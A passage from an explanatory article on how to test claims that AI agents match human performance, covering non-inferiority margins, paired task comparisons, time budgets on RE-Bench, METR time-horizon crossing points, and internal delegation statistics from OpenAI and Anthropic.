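| The agent beats the average person | The average of all attempts by a described group, including the failures, on the same tasks |
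| The agent beats the best person | Results from top performers whom the evaluator identified on other tasks |
| The agent does as well for the same time or money | Scores at several budgets, counting retries and the cost of checking |
| The agent is as reliable | Repeated results for both, and the rate of severe errors |
| The agent can replace someone in a job | Results for the whole job over a long period, including supervision and the work that no suite covers |

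Comparing an agent with whichever person scored highest is unfair to the agent, because the highest score is partly luck. Suppose 20 equally able people each attempt 50 tasks and have a 70% chance of success on every one. The top scorer will get about 82% by luck alone, so an equally able agent would appear 12 points worse. An evaluator can avoid this by using half of the tasks to find the best person and the other half to compare that person with the agent.

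Reliability is harder to measure in people than in agents, because a person who repeats a task remembers it. Evaluators usually have to give the task to several people instead, which mixes differences between people with each person's own inconsistency. If half of them would always succeed and half would always fail, the results look the same as if each person had a 50% chance of success. The distinction matters because a firm can give the work to someone who always succeeds. Giving each person several similar tasks would help to separate the two kinds of variation.

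The claim that an agent can replace someone requires the most evidence, since a job includes deciding what to do, asking colleagues and noticing when a request makes no sense. According to AI Engineer's write-up of a talk by METR's Joel Becker, a model that matches an expert reference on a benchmark may not match an expert in the setting the reader cares about. The best evidence would probably come from a firm that randomly assigned real cases to staff or the agent, then followed both sets of cases long enough for mistakes to surface.

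### Fixing a margin before the test

A common mistake is to conclude that an agent matches people because the difference between them isn't statistically significant. A small enough test will almost never find a significant difference, so this rule rewards evaluators for collecting little data.

Medical researchers faced the same problem when they wanted to show that a cheaper or gentler drug works about as well as the standard one, and they solved it with a non-inferiority test. They first choose a margin, the largest shortfall they would accept. They then calculate a confidence interval for the new drug's effect minus the standard drug's, and the new drug passes only if the whole interval lies above the negative of the margin.

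With a margin of 5 points, an agent's results could lead to any of these conclusions:

| 95% interval for agent minus people | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| +1 to +9 | The agent is better |
| −3 to +4 | The agent matches people |
| −4 to −1 | The agent is slightly worse, but still counts as matching |
| −12 to +3 | The test can't tell |
| −14 to −6 | The agent is worse by more than the margin |

SlackBench shows how easily a test can end without an answer. Its three human researchers, who could use AI tools, scored 84.5%, with a 95% interval of 77% to 92%. Imagine an agent that solves 80% of the 140 tasks. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the human score has a standard error of 15 / 3.92 = 3.8 points. The agent's standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 140), or 3.4 points. If the two scores are independent, then:

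standard error of the difference = √(3.8² + 3.4²) = 5.1 points

95% interval = −4.5 ± 1.96 × 5.1 = −14.5 to +5.5 points

The interval extends below −5, so the evaluator can't claim that the agent matches people within 5 points. It also extends above zero, so the evaluator can't claim that the agent is worse.

The true interval may be a little wider because SlackBench gives equal weight to each category, not each question. How agents access the data also matters. Li and colleagues found that letting agents read the exported chat files directly, instead of using search tools, improved pass rates by 7.85% on average, which is enough to change the outcome of a test with a 5-point margin.

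The evaluator has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because a margin of 15 points would turn this inconclusive test into a pass. It should come from what a failure costs. For a firm that cares only about money:

largest acceptable shortfall = saving per task / cost of an extra failure

If the agent saves $10 per task and each extra failure costs $200, the firm can accept a success rate up to 5 percentage points below people's. If each extra failure costs $2,000, the firm can accept a gap of only half a point, and showing that the agent is within that margin would take a far larger test.

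### Pairing people and agents on the same tasks

The independent calculation ignores the fact that people and the agent attempted the same tasks. If they tend to fail on the same ones, much of the uncertainty about task difficulty cancels out. Suppose one person attempts each of the 140 tasks, with these results:

| | Agent succeeds | Agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Person succeeds | 104 | 14 |
| Person fails | 8 | 14 |

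People solve 118 tasks and the agent solves 112, a difference of −4.3 points. Only the 22 tasks on which their results differ contribute to that difference. With b tasks that only the person solved, c that only the agent solved and n tasks in total:

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)² / n] / n

This gives a standard error of 3.3 points and an interval of −10.8 to +2.2. If the agent's success on a task were unrelated to people's, their results would differ on about 42 tasks, and the interval would run from −13.3 to +4.8. Pairing clearly narrows the interval, but not enough to settle whether the agent has matched people at a margin of 5 points.

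The same formula gives the number of tasks needed. The table assumes that people and the agent again get different results on about 16% of tasks, and that the evaluator wants an 80% chance of showing a match when the agent really is within the margin.

| True difference | Tasks for a 5-point margin | Tasks for a 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 490 | About 120 |
| Agent 2 points worse | About 1,370 | About 190 |

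One human attempt at each of 490 eight-hour tasks would cost about $390,000 at $100 an hour. Few evaluators can afford to show a close match on long tasks, so their only practical choice may be to use a wider margin and explain why.

More tasks won't make up for having too few people. If people's true abilities differ with a standard deviation of 6 points, the average of three people estimates the whole group's average with a standard error of 3.5 points, however many tasks they do. That alone adds almost 7 points to each side of the confidence interval, so an agent would have to score about 2 points higher than the three people before an evaluator could claim that it matches people like them within 5 points. With unlimited tasks and no true difference, an evaluator would need about 12 people for an 80% chance of showing a match.

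### How the time budget can reverse the result

RE-Bench shows that people and agents can change places when they get more time. Its machine-learning research tasks give a score of 0 for the starting solution and 1 for a strong reference solution, so there is usually room to improve. When METR introduced the suite in 2024, 61 experts had made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The comparison with the best agents depended on the time allowed for each task:

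| Total time per task | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours, across several attempts | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

Agents beat experts at AI research when both had two hours, but the experts gained more from additional time and beat the agents when both had longer. After two hours, many experts were probably still getting to know the problem, while an agent could already have tried several ideas.

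An agent and an expert can also cost different amounts for the same working time. If an hour of an agent's work costs $10 and an hour of an expert's costs $100, the agent can work for 20 hours for the price of two expert hours. An evaluator should therefore plot both scores once against time and once against cost, and report where the curves cross, if they do.

When measuring time horizons, METR set the pass mark for these tasks at the experts' average score after about eight hours. If human scores are roughly symmetrical around that average, about half of the experts would pass. An agent that passes half the time would then be about level with an expert given eight hours, and one that nearly always passes would be well ahead.

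Claude Opus 4.6 did well on a few of METR's public machine-learning research tasks in 2026, so the experts' narrow lead at eight hours has probably gone, at least on tasks like these. Passing an eight-hour mark still doesn't show who would be ahead after 32 hours, because a pass doesn't measure improvement beyond the mark.

### Where the human and agent curves cross

METR's standard time horizon uses a fixed 50% success rate, regardless of how often people succeed on tasks of the same length. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing agents with the people METR tested instead. It fits one curve to people's success rates and another to the agent's, then finds the task length at which the curves cross. Below that length, the agent is more reliable than those people.

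For GPT-5, the crossing was at about 4.5 hours, although its 50% horizon was 2.3 hours. METR's contractors had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, and their curve falls to 22% at 16 hours. Together, these figures imply roughly the following success rates:

| Task length | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 55% | 67% |
| 4.5 hours | 36% | 36% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 15% |

The argument for this measure is that people fail long tasks too. Extending the human curve to month-long tasks gives a success rate of about 3%, so it seems odd to require 50% from an agent before calling it human-level. The 3% figure is a long extrapolation, since METR had no human data on tasks anywhere near that long.

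By this measure, agents' horizons doubled every 1.9 months, while their 50% horizons doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. If both trends continue, agents would reach a one-month horizon in December 2026 as measured by the crossing point, and in November 2030 as measured by the 50% horizon.

The crossing point can grow so quickly because of how it depends on the slopes of the curves. With h as the 50% horizon and β as the slope:

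ln(crossing length) = (β of agent × ln h of agent − β of people × ln h of people) / (β of agent − β of people)

As the agent's slope approaches the human slope, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing length rises sharply. For the curves in the table, GPT-5's slope is about 0.88 and the human slope is about 0.54. If GPT-5's slope fell to 0.6 while its 50% horizon stayed at 2.3 hours, the crossing length would rise from 4.5 hours to 78 hours.

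This makes the measure fragile, because the slope is hard to estimate, as METR's March 2026 analysis showed. Even in the proposal, the measure shows only a noisy trend.

The proposal's preferred growth curve becomes infinite at a finite date, when agents would outperform the human baseline at every task length. A statistical comparison strongly favoured that curve over exponential growth, though the result depended on which early models the analysis included. An addendum reports that Claude Opus 4.5's slope already roughly matched the human slope.

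METR's objection, as the proposal describes it, is that the human success rates are too low because people had too little incentive to finish long tasks. The contractors' bonus scheme makes this plausible. The proposal responds by assuming stronger human performance on 16-hour tasks:

| Assumed human success at 16 hours | Predicted date when agents exceed people at every length |
|---|---|
| 22%, as measured | 2 September 2026 |
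| 50% | 28 December 2026 |
| 80% | 16 April 2027 |

The assumption about people's success rates moves the forecast dates by less than eight months, but it matters much more for judging a particular agent. If people kept their 92% success rate on one-minute tasks but succeeded half the time at 16 hours, GPT-5's crossing would fall from 4.5 hours to under 40 minutes. With 80% success at 16 hours, it would fall to about 14 minutes.

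The proposal is right that a claim of human parity needs human success rates, which METR's fixed 50% standard doesn't provide. But METR's objection is strong enough that its existing data can't support the claim either. The data can show only that an agent beats these contractors under this pay scheme. To support a broader claim, the evaluator would need to pay people to keep working and give them tasks that suit their skills.

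### From suite scores to real work

METR's November 2026 update included tasks that depend more on judgment. According to Newsroom America's summary, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But on evaluation design, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

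An evaluation can apparently meet METR's standard without being useful to its staff, so a conclusion can depend heavily on the standard used. Staff presumably reject many of their colleagues' ideas too. To test whether models match people on this task, METR would need to have reviewers score a mix of human and model designs without knowing which were which.

Company records come closer to real work, but they are harder to interpret. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed researchers' tasks without human intervention:

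| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of routine tasks and 10% of unusual ones. If researchers delegate equal numbers of each, its success rate is 40%. If they learn to send it four routine tasks for every unusual one, the rate rises to 58% without any change in the agent. The rate can also fall, because researchers who trust an agent more may give it harder work. For this reason, OpenAI warned that its figures don't isolate changes in capability.

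The grading also differs from a test suite's. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described using an AI agent to classify task outcomes and excluding the uncertain ones. If an agent clearly succeeds on 40 tasks, clearly fails on 40 and leaves 20 uncertain, this method gives a 50% success rate, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. OpenAI updated its method for the November figures, so they aren't directly comparable with September's.

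Counting only unaided successes makes sense for measuring autonomy, but it can understate how useful an agent is. In the September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. A researcher who spends five minutes advising an agent on a six-hour task still saves almost six hours.

The 46% figure doesn't show how agents compare with people, because there is no human success rate for the same tasks. A colleague given the same short instructions would also fail sometimes, or ask a question that might count as an intervention. The figure is also an average across tasks with very different success rates. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI estimated success at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. A job that includes both kinds of work would still need a person for much of it.

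Other companies' numbers may measure something else. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's 46% success rate with Anthropic's estimate that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August. To lead a task, Claude had to complete most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weighted tasks by human working time and partly relied on Claude's own ratings. The 26% is a share of Anthropic's work, so comparing it with OpenAI's success rate would be meaningless.

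OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. This suggests that researchers find agents very valuable, but not that agents could do the jobs of 40% of the team. The trade was hypothetical, and the remaining people could still direct the agents. Interviewees also complained about agents' research judgment.

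### Measuring what a better assistant adds

A randomised experiment avoids the problem of researchers choosing which tasks to delegate. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants tried to make the same model fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and allowed eight hours of active human time. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

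Random assignment prevents stronger researchers from systematically choosing the newer model, though chance can still make small groups unequal. The speed-up compares two assistants, so it doesn't show how much either improves on working without AI. It also comes from a single task with a measurable goal. Since only active human time counted, someone who left an agent running unattended could get a lot of work done without using up the eight hours. Active time is the right measure if people's time is the scarce resource, but not if a project has a deadline or little computing power.

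METR's earlier work found that some combinations of people and AI did worse than people alone, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. An evaluator who wants to know whether people still add anything should therefore test people alone, the agent alone and both together on the same tasks. If the agent alone does as well as the pair, that is stronger evidence that the agent can replace people than a win over unaided people, who may no longer be the realistic alternative.

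### Do benchmark horizons overstate workplace performance?

Ramez Naam argues that benchmark time horizons are much longer than the horizons models achieve inside AI companies. He compares horizons at 80% success inside OpenAI and Google with estimates of what METR's method would give for the same models. The benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the most advanced models on 1 September 2026, he puts the benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

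Naam's estimate of 12 minutes for the 80% horizon is plausible. If OpenAI's October success rates follow the kind of curve METR uses, they imply a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, though the 80% figure is extrapolated from two groups of longer tasks.

The 26.7-hour figure is much weaker evidence because Naam estimated it by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, into METR horizons. METR considers even its direct measurements unreliable above 16 hours. A safer comparison uses METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 at 50% success, which is still more than five times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's data. This is only a rough check because the models come from different companies, but there does seem to be a gap.

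Part of the gap may come from impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of 42 minutes. If 15% of the tasks at every length are impossible, the agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon then falls to 7.5 minutes, while its 50% horizon falls only to about 2.6 hours. Comparing 80% horizons can therefore exaggerate the difference between a carefully checked suite and ordinary requests.

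The time estimates may also assume different familiarity with the code. METR's times are for people new to the code, and on four issues in METR's own code, contractors took roughly 80 minutes longer than the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know the code, a 12-minute task could take a newcomer about 92 minutes, and Naam's ratio of 133 would fall to about 17. Random variation between people matters less than familiarity with the code. ErnestScribbler found that even a systematic timing error as large as the typical spread between people would change METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3.

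Selection probably works in Naam's favour. Researchers are unlikely to delegate many tasks they expect an agent to fail, so an agent would succeed less often across all of their work than on the tasks they delegate.

Naam is therefore right that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as the length of job an agent can take over at work. His exact ratios are much less certain, because they combine an extrapolated benchmark score with a workplace measure that has different tasks, people and grading. His claim that the gap is growing has a further weakness, because changes in what researchers delegate could hide improvements in the agents. Giving a random sample of OpenAI's delegated tasks to both agents and newcomers, and having the same grader score both, would show how much of the gap is real.

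### Questions to ask of a human-parity claim

1. Does "human level" mean a better average, the best human result, equal performance for the same cost, equal reliability or the ability to replace someone? Evidence for one of these rarely establishes another.
2. Are the people in the baseline the ones who would otherwise do the work, and did they have a reason to keep trying?
3. Did the evaluator choose the tasks without favouring those that agents fail or that users expect them to complete?
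4. Did people and agents have comparable information and tools, and did the same grader judge both?
5. How large a shortfall would count as a match, and did the evaluator settle this before seeing the results?
6. Does the whole confidence interval lie above that limit once it includes uncertainty about both the tasks and the people?
7. Would the answer change with four times as much time, or with equal spending?
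8. How often do people and the agent make mistakes that are expensive or hard to notice?
9. If the claim is about a job, what happened when the agent did that job, and how much human help did it need?
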